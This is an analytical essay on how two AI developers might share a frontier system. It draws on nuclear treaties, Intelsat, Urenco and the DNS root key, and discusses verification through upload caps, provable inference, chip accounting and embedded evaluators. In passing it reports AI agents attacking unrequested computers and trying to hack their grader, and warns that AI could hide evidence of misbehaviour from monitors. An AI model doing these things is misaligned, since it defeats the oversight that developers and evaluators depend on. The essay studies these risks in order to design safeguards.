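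ABACC has also had to inspect machines that one country wanted to hide. In 2004, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology, and the IAEA objected that its inspectors couldn't see enough. Later that year, Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a procedure that let inspectors track the uranium going into and out of the centrifuges while most of each one stayed covered. A and B would want something similar, since each company's engineers would inspect the other company and would learn a lot from seeing how it trains its models.

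No one has publicly shown that Argentina or Brazil has diverted nuclear material since 1991. This good record may not be due entirely to the inspections, because both governments had probably lost interest in building a bomb by the time they signed. The inspections have not yet been tested against a government determined to cheat. ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency, also cannot punish a violator. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other can suspend or end it and notify the UN and the Organization of American States.

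Argentina and Brazil were close to equal when they signed, and neither had a working weapon to give up, so they avoided the dispute over whether disarmament or international control should come first, which had defeated the Baruch Plan. This supports signing before A has a system worth more than anything B can offer in return. But at that stage, A and B might not take the danger seriously enough to give each other access.

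### From SALT to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union each limited its own arsenal in return for limits on the other's, but they never shared control of a weapon. They continued this arrangement, with interruptions, for more than fifty years, although they greatly changed what they counted and how they checked it.

| Agreement | Main limit | How weapons counted | How each side checked |
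|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Froze missile launchers at about 1,700 American and 2,350 Soviet | One per launcher, however many warheads it carried | Satellites and other means of its own |
| SALT II, 1979, never ratified | 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Once a side tested a missile type with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several | As before, with limits on hiding test data |
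| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | A fixed number of warheads for each missile type | On-site inspections, and monitors outside missile plants |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Actual warheads on each missile, but one per bomber | Up to 18 inspections a year |

SALT I counted launchers because satellites could see them but couldn't see how many warheads each missile carried. Both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim them at different targets. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, which SALT counted as 550 launchers even though they carried 1,650 warheads. Krepon (2019), in *SALT I, Fifty Years On*, calls the agreement "riddled with loopholes". He still considers it a historic accomplishment, because the two governments began to discuss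 what had been Soviet state secrets and started a process that eventually led to deep cuts.

Under New START, inspectors could count warheads directly. They arrived at a missile base at short notice, learned how many warheads each missile was declared to carry, and chose one missile. The hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing the design. Up to ten inspections a year took place at bases with deployed weapons. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared and the inspectors chose at random, they would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in ten inspections. These inspections only worked because each side already knew where the other's missiles were.

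Even the best of these agreements had odd counting rules. A B-52 bomber can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, but it counted as one warhead under New START. The two sides accepted this because bombers take hours to arrive, so neither side expected them to win a war by surprise. If an agreement on AI left this much uncounted, all the progress might take place in the uncounted part.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting the limits while they negotiated a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In their podcast that month, *(Just Like) New START is Over*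 (2026), Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended, there was no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said the declaration wouldn't force any country to comply. The Arms Control Association points out that the three countries, along with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, and that it has produced nothing tangible.

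China is a large part of the difficulty in agreeing on a new nuclear treaty. The United States wants China included, but China has less reason to accept limits because it has a little over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). China is also catching up. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) cite a projection that it will have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and conclude that agreements between only two countries are no longer suitable. An agreement between A and B would have the same weakness once a third developer, C, got close. China took decades to become a problem for Russia and the United States, but C might become one for A and B within months. C would refuse limits that kept it in third place, and A and B would hesitate to hold back while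 C caught up.

### The missile-cap analogy

Amodei has compared limits on AI to these treaties. He wrote in September 2026 that capping missile numbers "limited the potential for destruction while preserving each country's deterrent", according to ABC News. In a television interview the same weekend, he said that the two superpowers had each had "10,000 nuclear missiles pointed at each other" and had still recognised that this was too many. He was arguing for talks with China on a speed limit for AI, according to Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026).

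His figure is closer to the number of warheads. In 1990, each side declared just over 10,000 strategic warheads, but the Americans had only about 1,700 long-range missiles and the Soviets about 2,300. Both also had bombers. SALT I had failed to control most of this gap between missiles and warheads, which shows that a cap on one quantity can push the competition into another.

Anthropic's speed limit could have this problem. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the delay over time. If a developer finished a new model every 60 days and each depended on the one before, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days, and the developer would build about a fifth fewer models in the same period. If it finished one every 180 days,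 it would build only 7% fewer. A developer could therefore lose less time by building fewer models with larger improvements between them, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. Anthropic has no obvious reason to get around a rule it set for itself, but a rival required to follow the rule might.

The analogy is sound on one important point, which is that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on limits without trusting each other or ending their rivalry, as A and B would have to. It is weaker on deterrence, because a country with 1,550 warheads can destroy its enemy whether the enemy has 1,550 or has secretly added another 155. Extra warheads eventually stop mattering much, so each side can tolerate a little cheating.

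A lead in AI research may not level off in this way, because a hidden model, unlike a hidden missile, can help build the next one. Suppose a limit lets time horizons grow fourfold a year, and B obeys it while A secretly continues at the present rate of about tenfold. A's horizon would be 1.6 times as long as B's after six months and 2.5 times as long after a year.

Amodei thinks a speed limit would be harder to negotiate with China than a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He places an agreement to test models before release between the two in difficulty. The superpowers began with easier agreements, setting up a hotline and banning most nuclear tests in 1963, nine years before SALT I.

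### Companies, copies and self-improvement

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces a set of papers that call traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and propose alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. A and B's situation does differ from arms control in several ways, but not all of these differences put them at a disadvantage.

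Missile silos and submarines are big, expensive and slow to build. If inspectors count 400 silos this year, there won't be 4,000 next month, so occasional checks are enough. An agreement that counted AI models would be almost worthless, because weights are easy to copy. A and B could instead count the chips and data centres needed to run the models, which are at least physical objects.

A and B are companies, so any agreement between them would be a contract rather than a treaty, and their governments could forbid it or take over the system. But a court can make a company pay for breaking a contract. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment because no court could make the Soviet Union or the United States obey. A and B are subject to courts that can enforce their agreement, as long as a judge can act before the damage is done.

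A and B could also move faster than diplomats. Two companies could write a contract in a few months if their governments did not interfere. As *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* notes, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to enter into force. SALT I took two and a half years. Diplomats had time for this because weapons programmes were slow too. Gottemoeller (2025), who led the American negotiators for New START, told the Senate that the United States still had time to prepare for China's build-up because the threat would come only in the mid-2030s. A and B may have until 2027 or 2028, so they would have little time to correct a bad counting rule. The superpowers took 19 years to move from counting launchers in SALT I to limiting warheads in START I.

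A missile also stays the same until someone rebuilds it. Baruch worried that a country might need only 12 months to build a bomb using a stolen plant. If A got a usable copy of the shared system and had the necessary chips, A could start work on a successor the same day. Even swift punishment might come too late, so A and B would have to rely much more on preventing theft than the nuclear powers did.

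Unlike a missile, an AI system may try to get around its own locks. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The two keys for the Thor missile had to stop a British or American officer from acting alone. A and B would need locks that do this and also hold against the system they share.

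## What do agreements on shared infrastructure show?

The system that A and B share would run every day, earn money and need regular upgrades. In those ways it would be more like a telephone network or a factory than like nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers bargained over but hoped never to use. Rival countries and companies have shared infrastructure of this kind several times, and most of the arrangements lasted for decades.

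### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a worldwide system alone. Instead, Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to build one with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the agreement that set up Intelsat. The members paid for the satellites, at an estimated cost of $200 million, and owned them in proportion to what they paid. Comsat managed the system for all of them.

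The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) allocated votes by ownership. Comsat, the American member, had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Comsat could therefore win an ordinary vote alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the European members could block Comsat if they all voted together. But once a decision about the first satellites had been stuck for 60 days, Comsat usually needed only 8.5%, so it could proceed without Europe if the other three agreed.

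The Americans kept the most sensitive technology to themselves. Members could use inventions from the joint work without paying royalties, but the agreement excluded anything to do with launching satellites. Among the members, only the US government had suitable rockets, and similar rockets carried nuclear warheads. A could likewise share the model but keep its training methods secret, though B would then depend on A for every successor.

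Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons why the United States shared satellite communications technology that it could have kept to itself. The Soviet Union had just put the first man in space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also impress developing countries. His government didn't want the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they didn't have the technology.

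The Europeans accepted weak voting rights partly because the agreement was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in negotiating the permanent rules. The 1964 agreement set a target of January 1970 for those rules to take effect, but it had no expiry date and would continue until they did. They took effect in February 1973, so Comsat kept its majority three years longer than planned. The new rules capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

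Intelsat remained a shared organisation until 2001, long after other countries had caught up. By then it had lost business to domestic satellites, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against charging different prices meant it had to cut them in poor countries too. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to pay for goodwill in poor countries, and the members privatised the system.

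Forethought proposes early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI, though it doesn't claim that such a project would be a good idea. It notes that Intelsat's members signed within two years of the American law because few countries took part and they put off the hardest questions. A and B could also put off the hardest questions and sign a simple agreement that gives A the larger vote for six months and both companies equal votes afterwards. The equal votes should start automatically on a fixed date, even if the companies haven't settled anything else, so that they avoid Intelsat's three-year delay.

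Intelsat's voting rule would work differently with only two members. Comsat had many partners and needed the support of only some of them. If A has 61% of the votes and B has 39%, any rule that requires votes beyond A's own gives B a veto. A might also refuse to let its share fall. The United States gave up later influence because it cared most about the early decisions and expected its lead to shrink anyway. Forethought notes that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to do the same, and this would apply to a company too.

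### Urenco

In the 1960s, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands each developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. None of the three countries had a lead like the American one in satellites. Britain's reasons for sharing were largely political. *Spinning into Europe* (2002) finds that the British government wanted to join the Common Market, and that it limited the project to West Germany and the Netherlands to weaken France's leading role in Europe.

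The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, which led to the company Urenco. The treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each country the right to an equal stake. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the work, and all its decisions must be unanimous. It decides where to build plants, what to export and whether to transfer information to other countries.

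The treaty also covers future technology. No member may exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A member that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept. If they don't, the member can go ahead, but it must then offer them the results and wait up to another four months before using them. A similar clause would stop A from using its hours on the shared system to design a successor for itself. The deadlines would have to be much shorter, however, because AI time horizons would grow more than fourfold in eight months at the current pace.

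After ten years, any member could leave with one year's notice. The treaty provides for members to keep protecting secrets, and to keep the technology out of other countries' weapons programmes, after one leaves. A and B would need a similar provision, since a company that left would still know a great deal about the shared system.

The treaty's rules didn't prevent one of the most damaging leaks of nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in May 1972 at a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance. In September 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year the plant asked him to translate German centrifuge designs, and he had unsupervised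 access to them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers.

The three governments had agreed that nobody from a fourth country could see confidential information without the Joint Committee's consent. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1979), the British energy minister Norman Lamont told Parliament that nobody had asked the committee to clear Khan, and that the Dutch had not reported the apparent breach until long after it happened. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British archive file on the affair, describes ordinary security lapses rather than deception by Khan. A misunderstanding had put him to work on secret documents, and his employer let him take documents home to translate with his wife's help.

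Requiring a unanimous vote doesn't protect the partners if nobody calls one. The three countries had agreed on common security standards, but each was responsible for applying them at home. The Dutch had reason to keep quiet about an embarrassing mistake and to watch Khan in secret. Laufer reports that American intelligence officials twice persuaded them not to arrest him so that he could be watched. If A and B each guarded their own part of the project, the one that discovered a theft might similarly delay telling the other. They could instead give the joint company its own security staff, who would check contractors as well as employees and report every incident to both A and B at once.

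Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, more than two years after Khan left the Netherlands. He needed that time to turn drawings into working machines, and Pakistan had to buy the parts abroad. A thief with the shared system's weights and enough chips would face no such delay. The theft from the three-country partnership may also have helped three countries besides Pakistan, because Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea.

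Urenco survived the scandal, and World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026) reports that it has a record order book. The British and Dutch states each own a third, and two German energy companies, RWE and E.ON, share the rest. Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) reports that the German government would pay €4 billion for the German companies' third, which values the whole company at about €12 billion. France eventually gained a stake through a treaty signed in 2005, which let the French company Areva own half of the firm that controls Urenco's centrifuge know-how, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

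### CERN

After the Second World War, European physicists fell behind the Americans, who had bigger particle accelerators. No European country wanted to pay for a competitive machine by itself, so in 1953 twelve countries agreed to set up CERN, a joint laboratory near Geneva. They pooled their money to catch up with the United States, which led the field and wasn't a member.

CERN's member states pay according to their national income, but each has one vote, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has no more votes than Slovakia. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, which leaves little for a member to steal. When CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine, physicists at Russian institutes lost access to the machines but could still read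 the published results.

American physicists helped CERN compete with them. In 1952 a group at the Brookhaven laboratory told visitors from CERN about a new way of focusing particle beams, and the Europeans redesigned their planned accelerator around it. It started up in 1959 and was the most powerful in the world until Brookhaven finished a stronger one the next year. The Americans had little to lose by sharing, because scientists get credit for an idea by telling people about it. In 1993 Congress cancelled a giant accelerator in Texas that had become too expensive, and four years later the United States agreed to put $531 million into CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which was cheaper than building a competing machine.

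CERN is the model for the merged laboratory that Altman called the "Demis plan", but it suits the followers in AI better than the leader. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites CERN as a precedent for the joint project it proposes for countries outside the two leading powers. The paper argues that pooling makes sense because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it. It projects that the leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the chips for it $20.6 billion. A already has its system and could earn a fortune by keeping it, so CERN's example gives A little reason to share. B could use the example to threaten A, by saying it will pool its chips with a third developer if A refuses to share.

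### The internet's root

When someone types a web address, their computer relies on a worldwide directory called the domain name system. The root zone, at the top of this system, is a short list that shows where to find the directories for .com, .uk and every other ending. Whoever controls the list could in principle remove a whole country's addresses from it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in California, has managed the list since shortly after it was founded in 1998. Until 2016 it did so under a contract with the US government, which had to approve every change.

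Since 2010 a cryptographic key has protected the list against forgery. ICANN keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, one in California and one in Virginia. Each site has seven keyholders, who come from many countries and don't work for ICANN. Each keyholder has a metal key to a deposit box containing a smart card, and any three of the site's seven cards can activate the device. Keyholders meet about four times a year for a ceremony that follows a published script and that anyone can watch online. Another seven volunteers hold cards for restoring the key from a backup, which takes five of those seven cards.

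At each ceremony, the keyholders normally use the key to approve a second key for three months. The company Verisign uses that second key to sign the list as it changes. If the keyholders stopped meeting, the approval would run out, and many computers would stop accepting answers from the root. A and B's weekly permission to run the system would work in much the same way. Like the keyholders, their signatories could film every signing and publish the script, so that outsiders would notice an irregular signing.

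Having seven keyholders makes a lockout almost impossible if their absences are independent. If each had a 5% chance of being unavailable, the chance of having fewer than the required three would be about six in a million. In the spring of 2020, however, the pandemic kept almost all of them from travelling at the same time. Several sent their metal keys to ICANN by courier and watched by video while its staff carried out the ceremony. ICANN had nine months of approvals signed instead of three, in case the next ceremonies couldn't go ahead. The system kept running, but for a day ICANN had both the devices and enough keys to use them. A and B should agree on their emergency procedure in advance, because someone could use an improvised one as cover for cheating.

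The US government promised in 1998 to hand over its role within about two years, but kept it for eighteen. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much American agencies were spying on the internet, foreign governments pressed harder for a change. The Commerce Department announced in March 2014 that it would give up the role, on condition that no government or group of governments took its place. Some members of Congress objected, and four states sued to stop the handover. A judge rejected their request on 30 September 2016, and the contract expired that night. Groups representing internet companies, users, network operators and governments can now act together to remove ICANN's board.

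This is a rare example of a leader deliberately giving up control, and the change has lasted. When Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022 to cut off Russia's internet addresses, ICANN refused. But Washington may not have given up much. Its power over the list depended on other countries using the list, and if Washington had deleted a rival's addresses, they could have set up their own root. The signing key is also useless unless computers accept its signatures, and ICANN replaced it in 2018. By contrast, a stolen copy of A's weights would work without anyone else's approval, and nobody could cancel it.

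### The aircraft patent pool

American aircraft makers spent the years before the First World War fighting over patents in court. The Wright brothers had patented the basic method of steering an aeroplane, and an appeals court upheld their patent in January 1914 in a case against their main rival, Glenn Curtiss (ABA Journal, *Wright brothers awarded patent on flying machine*). Meanwhile, European makers moved ahead of the Wrights and Curtiss. *The Wright Brothers' Patent Nearly Grounded American Aviation* reports that the United States had no acceptable combat aircraft of its own design when it entered the war in April 1917, but adds that some economists doubt the patents were to blame.

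The government forced a settlement. In March 1917 a federal aviation committee proposed that the companies pool their patents. Wright-Martin, which had taken over the Wright patent, wanted a 5% royalty, and the committee offered 1.25%. The companies resisted until the committee promised them more orders and threatened to take the patents away, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June, and contracts worth millions of dollars followed immediately. The pool, called the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, opened in July and soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*.

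Under the original terms, members paid $200 for each aircraft they built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this and Curtiss $40, until each had collected $2 million. Any member could use every patent in the pool, but each still designed and sold its own aircraft, and none could veto what another built. Capped payments would suit A and B well. A could take most of the profits from the shared system until it had received an agreed sum for its lead, and the companies could then split the profits equally.

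The pool lasted 58 years. Critics attacked it as a trust from the start, and in 1975 the Justice Department ended it on antitrust grounds, arguing that companies have less reason to compete in research if they must share what they invent. A and B's agreement is meant largely to weaken their incentive to race, so the effect that makes it safer could also get it into legal trouble.

The US government could put similar pressure on AI developers, because it buys their products and can regulate them. A promise of large contracts might persuade A to share even if B had nothing comparable to offer. But in 1917 the government wanted more aircraft as quickly as possible. If it wanted more AI just as urgently, it might insist on sharing and oppose any veto that slowed the work.

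### What the leaders got, and what members could take

| | Why the leader shared | How long it lasted | What a member could take if it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Prestige, ground stations abroad, and no AT&T monopoly | 37 years | Technical knowledge, but no satellites |
| Urenco | European politics, with no clear leader in the technology | 55 years so far | Knowledge of centrifuge designs |
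| CERN | The leader stayed outside, but shared ideas freely | 72 years so far | Published results |
| Internet root | Foreign pressure, and an old promise to let go | US approval of changes ended after 18 years | No key that others would have to accept |
| Aircraft patents | Government orders and threats | 58 years | Nothing secret, since patents are public |

These examples leave out plans that nobody carried out, such as NATO's Multilateral Force, so they make sharing look easier than it is. The leaders in them all shared to gain allies, customers or orders, rather than out of fear of an accident, and they could see fairly soon whether they were getting what they wanted. B's main offer to A is a lower risk of catastrophe, which is hard to measure even afterwards. A's leaders may therefore find it harder to defend the agreement to shareholders than Comsat's did.

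Arrangements often survived when the followers caught up, provided that the terms changed too. Intelsat lasted another 28 years after cutting the American share of the votes. But the followers took years to become serious competitors, which gave the members time to renegotiate. B could catch up with A within months of getting access to the shared system, so the companies would do better to write the later terms into the first contract than to renegotiate every time their positions changed.

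Only Urenco depended on keeping a secret of great military value, and that secret reached Pakistan within five years of the treaty taking effect. The model weights would be an even more attractive target. If B's staff could read them, B would have to be as careful as A with every contractor, and one failure at either company would be enough to leak them. Intelsat had an easier time because its main assets were satellites in orbit, which a country couldn't take with it if it left, as it could with three months' notice. Running the shared system in a guarded building, with weights that neither company can read, would also make it harder for a departing company to take the weights.

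A and B could also depend on each other's hardware, as Intelsat depended on other countries' ground stations. Suppose each company supplies half the chips for the shared system, and agents do nearly all the research. A company that took a usable copy and left would have half as many agents and half as much compute for experiments, so its research would go about half as fast as the joint project had. That wouldn't stop a company determined to have sole control, but it would give both companies a reason to stay that doesn't depend on trust.

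## Could each developer check that the other was keeping the agreement?

An inspector would find nothing missing after the weights were copied, so A and B would have to look for other signs of cheating. They would have at least five things to check, and the methods for checking some are much more mature than those for others.

| What each company needs to know | Main ways to check | State in late 2026 |
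|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a secret copy of the weights | Limits on outgoing data, a guarded building | Anthropic already limits uploads to prevent theft |
| The logs show all use of the system | Signed records of which model answered, accounting for chip time | Prototypes |
| Nobody is training a secret successor | Accounting for chips and power, mutual inspection, whistleblowers | Proposals, plus the first embedded evaluators |
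| Nobody is training another model on the system's outputs | Inspection of training data | Depends on embedded evaluators |
| The system has no hidden loyalty to one company | Tests, and study of the weights and training data | Early research |

### Keeping the weights in the building

The weights are a huge file, while the system's answers are mostly text. A data centre can therefore limit how much data leaves, so that the answers get out but stealing the weights is very slow. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. At 100 megabits a second, copying them out would take about 44 hours. If the building let out only one gigabyte a day, it would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

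Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this reason, but they point out that a developer's servers now produce roughly a terabyte of tokens a day. A daily cap of one gigabyte would block 99.9% of that, and a cap high enough for all of it would allow the weights to be sent out in two days. They propose checking the model's answers. A model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A checker who knows the seed can rerun the request and see whether the same tokens come out. A piece of the weights sent in place of an answer would almost certainly fail this test.

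A simple cap on outgoing data might be enough for the shared system if only the two companies' researchers use it. The agents could run their experiments inside the host's building and send out only reports and code. One gigabyte a day among 2,000 researchers is half a megabyte each, or about 80,000 words, which is more than a researcher is likely to read in a day. If A and B started selling access to customers, they would outgrow the cap and need the second check too.

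Neither method helps with a readable copy that A kept from before the agreement. A two-terabyte copy fits on a single drive, so B has no realistic way to search for it. B has a better chance of noticing if A uses the copy, because using it takes a lot of chips.

### Which model answered, and who asked

B also has to know that A isn't secretly giving it a weaker model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype, FlashProve, that could let B check this. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short piece of data that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach to any answer a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI.

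The proofs are quick to check but take a lot of computing to make. For a model with 400 billion weights, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Making proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. This is still a large improvement since February, when *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best methods of this kind at thousands of times slower than normal running.

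Nobody would prove every answer at that price, but B could ask for proofs of a random sample after receiving the answers. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computing bill. If A had used a weaker model for 10,000 of a million answers, B's sample would contain about ten of them, and the chance of it containing none would be less than one in 20,000.

Some methods are less demanding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a compact fingerprint of the calculations inside a model as it answers, which reveals whether someone has changed the model. Checking the fingerprint requires repeating the calculations with the model's weights, so a machine inside the guarded building would have to do it. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Customers and auditors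 want to know that the model in use is the one that passed the tests, so developers have a reason to build these tools even if no rival asks for them.

FlashProve isn't ready to settle a dispute worth billions. Pogorelec notes that its makers don't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match. FlashProve also can't show that A asked the system nothing else, because B can request proofs only for answers it knows about.

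B would need complete logs for that. The server program that A and B wrote together could record every request, and the companies could compare the chip-hours those requests used with the chip-hours the hardware supplied. If 50,000 chips ran for a day, they supplied 1.2 million chip-hours. If the log and the maintenance records account for 1.12 million, somebody has to explain the other 80,000. Electricity meters would provide a second measure of hardware use that doesn't depend on the software.

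A and B should keep the logs on separate machines that neither company nor the shared system can alter. METR spent three weeks stress-testing some of Anthropic's agent-monitoring systems in March 2026, and did the same at OpenAI in October with help from Redwood Research. It found new vulnerabilities at both companies and warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

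### Finding a secret successor

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that details how to detect forbidden training. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. The treaty proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is well below the computing used to train today's leading models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the limit.

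The treaty relies mainly on tracking chips because they are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval.

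Inspectors would then have to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, until someone develops tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that can make this check. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they let a developer build a stronger model without exceeding the computing limit.

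They believe this would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they concede that it could become less effective if AI advances or developers change how they build it. Verification could also leak sensitive information, the United States would give up its lead, and the political will for such a treaty didn't exist. They add that monitoring could become impossible if governments wait until chips are more widespread.

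A and B could find each other's chips more easily than the parties to the treaty could. They buy from a few suppliers and rent from a few cloud companies, so an auditor could compare purchase records and contracts with what is in the data centres. But it would be harder than under the treaty to know what the chips were doing. A might legitimately have a hundred thousand chips serving its older models to customers, and much of today's training can look like ordinary use because it consists of a model attempting tasks while computers score the results. Every efficiency gain the shared system found would also reduce the number of chips needed for a secret successor, so the companies would have to revise their thresholds every few months.

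Employees might notice violations that the meters miss. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 98%. If AI agents do most of the work and only ten people know, the chance drops to 18%. The agreement would have to protect people who report violations, particularly since OpenAI has fired safety researchers for sharing information with an outside organisation.

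Secret training on the shared system's outputs would be harder to detect, because both companies have a right to the outputs. The cap that makes the weights so slow to steal would do little to prevent this training, since a gigabyte a day is about 250 million tokens of text. The most direct check would be to inspect the training data for each company's other models, but neither company would let its rival's engineers do that.

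### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator could look at the data instead. Amodei calls these evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pacing and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to let evaluators in, on rather different terms.

Anthropic said in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine.

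OpenAI's four evaluators have narrower jobs. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are examining whether training rewards models for subverting their developer's control, whether such behaviour appears in tests or internal use, and whether it would show in a model's reasoning. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which the model learns from scores on its attempts. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

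The fourth evaluator, Transluce, has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a few models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the full report. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, and it says the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-level access.

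Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

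The other developers that signed the White House accord have promised less, because the outside auditor it calls for doesn't have to work inside the company.

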